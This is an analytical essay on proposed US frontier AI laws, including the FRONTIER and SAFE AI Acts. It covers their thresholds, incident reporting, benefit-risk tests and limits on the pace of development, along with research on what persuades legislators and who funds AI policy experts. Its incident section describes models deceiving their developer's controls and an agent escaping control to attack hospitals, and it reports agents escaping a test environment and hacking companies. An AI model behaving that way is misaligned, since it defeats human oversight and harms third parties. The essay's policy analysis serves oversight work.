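| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Obey an emergency order from the commerce secretary | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee | Yes | No |
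| Send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | No |
| Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which reports at least every six months | Yes | No |

Even if Birch had spent $12 billion of its investors' money, as much as Alder, it would still avoid the last five duties, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests. If the drafters had required only one, a heavily funded start-up with few customers would have counted as large.

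Birch must publish a report with its model, but the report may contain little about danger. Developers have to include the risk assessments they carried out under their safety plan, and Birch doesn't need a safety plan.

A single new contract could make Birch a large developer. If the contract raised its three-year revenue from $40 million to $51 million, and Birch had spent at least $1 billion on AI, its status would change on the first day of the next month. Once the bill was fully in force, Birch would have 90 days to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and register. Because the threshold applies to three-year revenue, earning $40 million every year would also put Birch well above it, with a total of $120 million.

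The July bill at least covers Birch. Under the June draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so Birch would have had no frontier-developer duties. The sponsors call the July version a "risk-based framework" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, but developers of equally capable models can still have very different duties.

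### Two incidents

FRONTIER's reporting duty depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

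If an agent running on Alder's model attacked a hospital group's computers and destroyed $1.3 billion worth of records and equipment, the attack would meet the definition's conditions on human oversight and damage, provided nobody was supervising the agent. Alder would have to report the attack to the under secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it happened. If lives were in imminent danger, Alder would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Birch would have the same duties if its model had done this. Alder might argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since a risk has to be foreseeable to count as catastrophic.

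Now suppose the attack destroys only $300 million of property and seriously injures 20 patients. Both figures are below the threshold, so no catastrophic risk has materialised. If the agent escaped from Alder's systems and acted against its instructions, Alder must still report the incident, because loss of control is reportable regardless of the damage. But if the agent attacked the hospitals on a criminal's instructions, Alder has arguably not lost control of the model. Nobody has stolen the weights or deceived Alder's monitors either, so FRONTIER might not require a report, even though the patients' injuries are the same.

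The bill does not define loss of control, so officials and courts would have to decide how much disobedience counts. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 would probably qualify, even if the damage was far below $1 billion. The bill exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but has no such exemption for loss of control.

The Future of Privacy Forum found that under the state laws, incidents such as a theft of model weights generally count only if someone suffers actual harm. State officials would therefore learn of fewer near misses than they would under FRONTIER's rule, which requires a report while there may still be time to prevent the harm.

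### What the definitions leave out

The state laws and FRONTIER cover three of the main fears about advanced AI: help with weapons, crimes that AI commits by itself, and escape from human control. Under these laws, a model that might kill 51 people and one that might kill everyone both pose a catastrophic risk, and their developers have the same duties. Extinction may not need its own category to trigger a report or an emergency order, since most of the ways AI could kill everyone would involve a weapon or a loss of control. But the risk of extinction might justify stronger measures than a temporary order.

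The definition would not cover a slow decline in human influence. Suppose companies, courts and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time lawfully and for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take those decisions back. None of these steps need involve a crime or a model evading control, and a developer would never have to file a report within 72 hours.

The definition also excludes harms that add up across many incidents. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand businesses in unrelated attacks, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Because the bill does not define "incident", a prosecutor might argue that thefts by one faulty model were all a single incident. The June draft would have avoided this problem because it did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The sponsors restored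 that requirement in July, which brought the bill into line with the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the requirement in its summary of the July bill without explaining it.

The word "foreseeable" also matters, because many general warnings about AI concern behaviour that nobody can predict. To rely on the definition, an official needs evidence that a particular model could cause a particular kind of harm. European rules cover a wider range of harms, and CSIS lists infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm among the EU's concerns. However, a broader list makes it less clear to a company what it must look for.

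### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers must manage, but not how much danger is acceptable. FRONTIER sets that standard in a separate definition, which IVOs would apply to the very largest developers. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

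In the simplest version of this test, an IVO would multiply each possible benefit and harm by its probability and compare the totals. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and the IVO values each life at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies commonly use. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened.

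Extinction makes the calculation even less stable, because the result could depend on how an IVO interprets the word "material". At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the model would fail if it had more than a 1 in 4 million chance of killing everyone. No existing evaluation can distinguish that probability from zero. But an IVO might decide that such a small chance is not a "material" risk and ignore it.

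The bill also leaves open whose benefits count, and whether an IVO should compare the model with those already available. A new model that is slightly better than its rivals might seem enormously beneficial compared with having no AI, but much less so compared with the next-best product. The IVO would weigh the benefits only against catastrophic harms, so it would not count fraud, discrimination or an accident that killed 40 people.

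A very useful model could also pass with poor safeguards. Suppose the developer of the model with $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm could halve that harm by adding a $5 million safeguard. The model would pass without it, and under the bill an IVO would recommend only the corrective actions needed to reach the acceptable level. A rule requiring developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would work better here.

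Nobody can carry out this calculation reliably today, but the test can still be useful as a standard for professional judgement. Drug regulators make comparable judgements about benefits and risks without reducing them to a single figure, though they have clinical trials to rely on. AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund the evaluators. Under FRONTIER, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and these requirements would probably matter more in practice than the formula in the definition.

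### Limits on the pace of development

FRONTIER's tests apply to particular models and to the companies that make them. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also let the government regulate how quickly models improve. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the wording from experts and safety leaders.

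The draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a developer to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit what it puts into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote these clauses in *The strongest AI bills yet* and conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

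The clauses base a legal power on an argument about self-improving AI. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, until people no longer have time to check one before it builds the next. Under SAFE, CAISI could restrict the speed of development before any model posed the imminent catastrophic risk that a FRONTIER emergency order requires. This power is more flexible than the Human Control Over AI Act that Representative Ro Khanna planned in September, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

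CAISI would have to decide what to measure. It might say, for example, that a developer's best score on an agreed set of research tasks could not rise by more than 10 percent in three months. The developer might not discover that it had broken the limit until it tested a finished model. Limits on inputs, such as the number of chips or AI agents working on research, are easier to check in advance. But they have the same weakness as the computation threshold, because a better algorithm can improve a model without using more of these inputs. Human oversight is also hard to define, since someone who approves hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day may understand very few of them.

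Two weeks before the draft appeared, Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing AI development means or how to implement it. The differences between existing proposals support his objection. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed, while SAFE refers to a rate of growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An inspector could check the dates, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger". Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

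SAFE's drafters left the choice of measure to CAISI, which could adjust the limits as evidence improved. The disadvantage is delay. Hashim and colleagues note that the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, when AI might already be doing much of the research that the limits were supposed to slow.

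### Do the thresholds put a price on lives?

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the bill resembled SB 53 and used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. In *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, an article for the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) asked how many potential victims it takes for AI to count as a catastrophic danger, and answered, "More than 50, according to Anthropic".

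Applying the threshold does not require anyone to convert lives into money, even though dividing $1 billion by 50 gives an apparent price of $20 million a person. The figures for deaths and financial loss are alternatives, so an incident that kills 51 people is catastrophic even if it causes no financial loss. The benefit-against-risk test is more open to the complaint that it puts a price on lives, because an IVO that did the full calculation would have to value them in dollars.

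Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" without addressing the number. FRONTIER's drafters answer the complaint mainly through the bill's other provisions. The threshold triggers extra duties for developers and does not make smaller harms lawful. States would keep their general laws, so the family of one person killed by an AI system could still sue for negligence. A loss of control that put a single life in imminent danger would also require a call to law enforcement within 24 hours. Without some threshold, every fatal accident involving a frontier model would count as a catastrophe, and officials could miss the worst dangers among the routine reports.

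This answer is weaker where the threshold limits what the government may stop. Under Anthropic's draft, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above one of the two figures from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. They could not use that power against a model likely to kill 40 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. FRONTIER's emergency orders depend on the same figures, but officials could still use any other powers they had against a model that threatened 40 people.

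## What does the evidence say about what moves legislators?

Researchers have run a few experiments on what wins legislators' attention or support, mostly in US state legislatures, which together have far more members than Congress and so allow larger samples. None of these experiments compares a draft law with a warning about extinction. The closest ones compare stories with expert information, or a briefing with no briefing.

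### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested how legislators respond to different ways of presenting AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The rest of the content varied at random:

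- The narrative version told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- The expert version gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet.
- The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website.

Each version had two framings, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics, for six emails in all. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked a link to more material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

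Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices engaged with a control email, about 134 would engage with a narrative. The researchers concluded that expert information and narratives worked equally well. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

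Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states with little experience of AI law. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI policy today. The emails went out about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an office that now hears about AI every week may react differently. A click also takes almost no effort, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later sponsored a bill or changed a vote.

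The distinction between stories and expertise is also different from the distinction between abstract warnings and practical proposals. The story of Robert Williams describes a real person and a specific failure but proposes no law, and a fact sheet may not propose one either. Someone warning of extinction could tell a story about a future disaster or cite a survey of researchers, and someone promoting a bill could use either method. The result mainly suggests that a science-policy organisation can tell a good story without losing the attention of legislators who want facts.

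### Briefings on pending bills

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that came closer to actual lawmaking because it measured support for real bills in an unnamed state legislature. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, individually briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. Each briefing covered four bills, which Zelizer had chosen at random from a list of 16. The staffer explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, but did not endorse any bill.

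Zelizer compared 1,216 pairs, each made up of one of 76 legislators and one of 16 bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others, a relative increase of more than 60 percent. Cosponsoring is a much stronger commitment than clicking a link, because it puts the legislator's name on the bill.

In one briefing, the staffer criticised a bill with a drafting error serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful lobbyists. The sponsor corrected the error before the floor vote, but support was still about 17 percentage points lower among members who had received the briefing than among the others, 93 percent of whom voted for the bill. Zelizer warns against reading too much into this result, because it comes from a single bill that he singled out afterwards.

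Most of the increase in support after a briefing came from legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Those who had rarely done so hardly responded. Zelizer concludes in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that information polarised support, because it convinced likely supporters but not likely opponents. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying mostly helps legislators do what they already want.

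Veterans' bills were also an easy case. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and only one of the six bills that reached the floor received any votes against it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a well-known issue such as Obamacare. A bill on frontier AI would probably fall between these extremes, with well-funded opponents but many members who have not yet taken a firm position.

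In another of Zelizer's experiments, caucus members discussed randomly chosen bills as a group, and support rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Legislators usually support fewer bills from the other party even when they and the sponsor have similar views, and the discussions nearly eliminated this gap. A non-profit that wants support from both parties on a contested subject might therefore do better to bring members together than to brief them separately.

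### Agreement on problems, disagreement on remedies

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) followed up the 2021 email experiment with a survey of state legislators' views on AI. Of the 7,355 legislators invited, 129 responded, from 44 states. Because the response rate was only about 2 percent, the sample may contain an unusual number of people interested in AI. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

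The two parties largely agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. When asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, as did 70 percent of Republicans.

They disagreed more about remedies. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Support for increasing the government's own expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. About 45 percent of respondents supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties.

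The researchers found a similar pattern in state laws. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents denied that such bias existed. The sponsor dropped that requirement and focused on public access to information about the software. The bill then passed unanimously.

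Expert support may also have helped. Both parties ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing had no academic witnesses and passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill on facial recognition, which attracted some Republican votes. But the bills concerned different subjects, so the witnesses may not explain the difference in votes.

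These findings are a problem for people who favour practical proposals. Legislators can share a general concern about AI without committing to anything, but a proposal for a new agency or penalty gives them something to oppose. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that vagueness can be a useful way to get some regulation started, though it may make the resulting policy harder to carry out. Vagueness can also do no more than postpone the disagreement, because a law eventually has to specify who must do what.

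General concern does not always lead to detailed analysis. For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The committees emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk were mostly brief and unspecific. Legislators who rely on these reports would learn that AI needs responsible governance but get little help deciding what to require.

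### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in three online experiments, recruiting 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. People in the main groups read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

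In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was of borderline statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

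Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the claim that these warnings distract the public from present harms, but a government might still neglect those harms, because a committee can't take up two issues at once as easily as a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like portrayals of AI, makes the related point that the experiments leave open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

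Extinction warnings may also fail to mobilise many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers argue that campaigns about everyday harms would create public demand for regulation, which could then cover larger risks too. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and want such a campaign to happen. They also tested the messages on the public, so the results are only indirect evidence of what might persuade a legislator.

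### Events as a rival explanation

Legislators may respond more to what AI systems do than to anyone's message. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

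This is a large change for a single year, but ChatGPT may not have caused all of it. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk around the time of the second. The surveys cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effect of these warnings, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences.

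Several causes coincided again in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies' systems. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies "are gambling with our lives", Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In it, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

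Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Coxon had an unusual claim to sincerity because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies another difference, that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

Public opinion had also changed. Fortune (2026) observes that when the senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, many people saw it as an internal company dispute. By spring 2026, a majority of Americans opposed new data centres. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who already distrusted the industry, though often for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as electricity prices.

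Legislators reacted within days. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) describes growing numbers calling for regulation, and Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) notes alarm in both parties. On 10 September, Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, cited the resignation and listed five things Congress should do:

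1. Create a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation.
2. Require developers to get models certified before release, with kill switches and a rule that a person must approve any rewriting.
3. Make companies liable for AI agents on open networks and require them to buy insurance.
4. Set criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model.
5. Hold hearings with researchers and protect whistleblowers.

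In this case, a warning led Khanna to list practical measures within two days. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill had also combined a new agency, permits, liability and criminal penalties, although there is no sign that he used its text. His list suggests that an abstract argument can revive practical ideas already in circulation.

The hacking incidents gave legislators evidence to cite, and the resignation seems to have prompted the sudden rush of activity. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when he announced his proposed ban on superintelligence, five days before Coxon resigned. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also cited the incidents when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed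 any doubt about the danger. The rush came after the resignation, but Congress had been away for part of the summer, so some members might have acted in September anyway.

### The Senate talks

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were already negotiating the bill with the best prospects before Coxon resigned. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) traces it to a similar bill from Thune and Klobuchar that passed committee in the previous Congress. Thune was now the Senate majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so the sponsors had unusual influence over whether the Senate would consider the new bill.

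*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the bill might be introduced the following week. Gold's sources thought no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the "AI policy window is open, for now", using John Kingdon's term.

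The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary would have been able to ask developers to prove they were meeting it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Cruz described the bill's purpose more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 11 September the negotiators were again disagreeing about how far to go.

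Opposition came from both parties. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the talks. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president to control AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves. He also signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections.

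On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for a small bill requiring AI systems to have a kill switch under the companies' control. He thought a broader bill would be impossible before the elections and probably afterwards.

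By 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, the main talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead but that the two parties had not agreed on the bill.

### Attention, text and opposition

Widespread attention to AI in September was not enough to move Congress to act. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described a legislature in alarm, but the members who called for action could not schedule a vote, and Johnson, who decides what reaches the House floor, was unconvinced.

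A general shortage of bill text does not explain the failure, because the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill were both ready. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also had a bill to require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The warnings revived interest in several of these bills, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

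But the senators with the most influence lacked a text they could all accept. If Cruz and Klobuchar had settled their differences in August, they could have introduced the bill while attention was highest, which is a reason to prepare early. An outside group could have helped by finding wording that both sides could defend, as outside experts may have done on preemption in the House.

Even an agreed text would have needed support from the House and the president. Political opposition is therefore the best explanation for why no law passed that autumn, and the unfinished negotiations help explain why the Senate bill did not reach a committee vote. The two causes may be connected, because senators have less reason to make painful compromises in September if they expect the House to ignore the result.

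Solender points out that crises often produce bipartisan laws, such as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws of 2021 and 2022. President Biden supported all three. In 2026, the president rejected both the warning and the proposed response. The comparison suggests that a crisis is most likely to produce such laws when the people who control the agenda accept that there is a crisis.

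Obstacles remained in late November, when committees were competing over who should lead on AI, according to a New York Times report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. A better draft or another warning would not settle that contest.

### A direct test

Researchers could compare practical text with abstract warnings by adapting the 2021 email experiment. A non-partisan organisation would contact all state legislative offices about the same danger, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. It would assign each office at random to one of four groups:

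| | No draft bill | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | Background on the organisation | A three-page bill requiring incident reports, with a cost estimate |
| **Warning** | Experts' statement that AI could cause a catastrophe | The same statement and the same bill |

The messages would need to come from the same sender and be equally easy to read. Otherwise, an office might respond to a famous signatory or a shorter email rather than to the content. The fourth group matters because policy window theory predicts that a warning and a draft will work better together than separately.

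The main outcome should be whether the legislator sponsors or cosponsors a relevant bill within a year. Researchers could also record requests for meetings and check whether new bills copy distinctive phrases from the draft. Clicks would be useful only for finding out where legislators lost interest, for example if warnings produced many clicks but no bills.

Bill sponsorship is rarer than clicks, so measuring it requires a large sample. If 2 percent of offices would sponsor or cosponsor a relevant bill without any help, a study of about 7,300 offices could reliably detect an increase to roughly 3 percent from either the warning or the draft. Any extra benefit from combining them would need to be about twice as large as that increase to be detected.

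Legislators also talk to one another. Zelizer found signs that the effects of his briefings spread between colleagues, which would reduce the measured difference between legislators who were briefed and those who weren't. Researchers could limit this problem by giving every member of a chamber the same message, but there are only 99 state chambers, so the results would be much less precise. As a compromise, they could vary the number of offices contacted in each chamber and measure how far the effect spreads.

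To test whether events matter, the organisation could choose half of the offices at random and contact them only after the next serious AI incident. If the draft had little effect before the incident but a large one after it, that would support writing bills before anyone wants them. Other things would also change between the two dates, so the comparison would be imperfect, but the four groups would still be comparable with one another at each date.

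If a charity running the study urged legislators to adopt the draft, it would have to count the cost as lobbying. Legislators would not know they were in an experiment, so the organisation should send only accurate warnings and bills it is willing to see become law. Results from state legislatures might not apply to Congress, where party leaders have more control over what reaches a vote.

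## Whose interests do the drafters serve?

A legislator who accepts a ready-made bill saves weeks of work but has to trust that the drafter has not left out a better remedy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compares expert advisers to people helping a visitor decide where to eat. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to one restaurant, while an "honest broker" describes all the restaurants nearby and leaves the choice to the visitor. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

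By this standard, drafting a bill is nearly always advocacy, because a bill gives one answer to each question it covers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) acts as an advocate when it proposes that federally funded research centres test AI models, however careful its memo is. The Office of Technology Assessment and California's working group came closest to being honest brokers in this field, and neither wrote bills. The Office usually set out options without choosing among them, and the working group took no side on SB 1047. But even a broker has to decide which options to describe. The California group, for example, left liability out of its principles.

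A drafter could come closer to brokering by writing several versions of a disputed clause and explaining who would gain from each. But Pielke thinks brokering usually takes a group of people who disagree, since a single expert rarely knows every option or presents them all fairly. Small non-profits tend to hire people who share their aims, so it is more realistic to ask them to be open about what they want and who pays them than to expect them to act as brokers.

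### Who pays the experts?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The foundation, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to remote catastrophes and to licensing rules that suited the leading developers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

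Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and did not direct its fellows' work. That is believable, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because a funder can influence policy by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for, without instructing the experts. Still, Bordelon showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not trace any clause of a bill to a donor's wishes.

That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, placed in Senate offices. The society said the companies had no part in choosing them. FAS had faced similar questions in 2022, when Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had contributed to a fund for FAS fellows in the White House science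 office. An office without its own AI specialists may have little choice but to accept help funded by someone with a stake in AI.

In December 2023, Bordelon reported that staff at RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order included measures RAND had recommended, among them a requirement that developers of the largest models report to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological security. It confirmed that it had helped, but said that the administration had asked for its advice and that donors did not influence its findings.

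When Biden signed the order, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, so he had a role in governing a company that the order would regulate. He stepped down as trustee that December, and Anthropic later said he had done so to avoid conflicts over policy. Officials could have weighed RAND's advice better if all these ties had been public while they were drafting the order. The ties don't make the reporting duty a bad idea, since the government had good reasons to want the information and RAND had people who understood the subject.

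That same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the standards agency. They had heard that it planned to fund outside research for its new AI Safety Institute, and complained that it had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also said that papers in the field often cited mainly one another and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. NIST answered that it was considering a competitive process. Jay Obernolte, who signed the letter, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so he wanted more oversight of AI despite his concern about the independence of AI safety research.

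Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, according to press reports that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order, which RAND had helped to write, in January 2025, but its computation threshold remains in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

Companies now also put large sums directly into AI politics. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports AI safeguards. Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The two organisations are separate, and ARI has good reasons to oppose broad preemption. Still, a legislator who hears from Carson about a frontier AI bill ought to know about the donation.

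### Groups that could gain from the law

The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest AI developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would create a market for assessing AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan collected comments in support of the bill from nine organisations, two of which, Fathom and AVERI, work mainly on verification or auditing.

Fathom says it "developed and championed" the verification model, and that the bill gets the fundamentals right. It is a charity funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. It therefore has no shareholders, but its reputation and appeal to donors depend partly on whether governments adopt its idea. Fathom does not say in its statement whether it would apply for a licence itself. AVERI, the other group, announced in January 2026 that its early funders included Fathom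 and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit from wider demand for audits. Support from Fathom and AVERI therefore counts for less than support from two unconnected groups would.

One way to check for self-interest is to see whether people with nothing to sell want the same thing. Fathom's main request is that the government have more ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, had asked for something similar in June. Fathom's request would also make verifiers' findings matter more, but Bullock's agreement suggests that the bill does have a gap.

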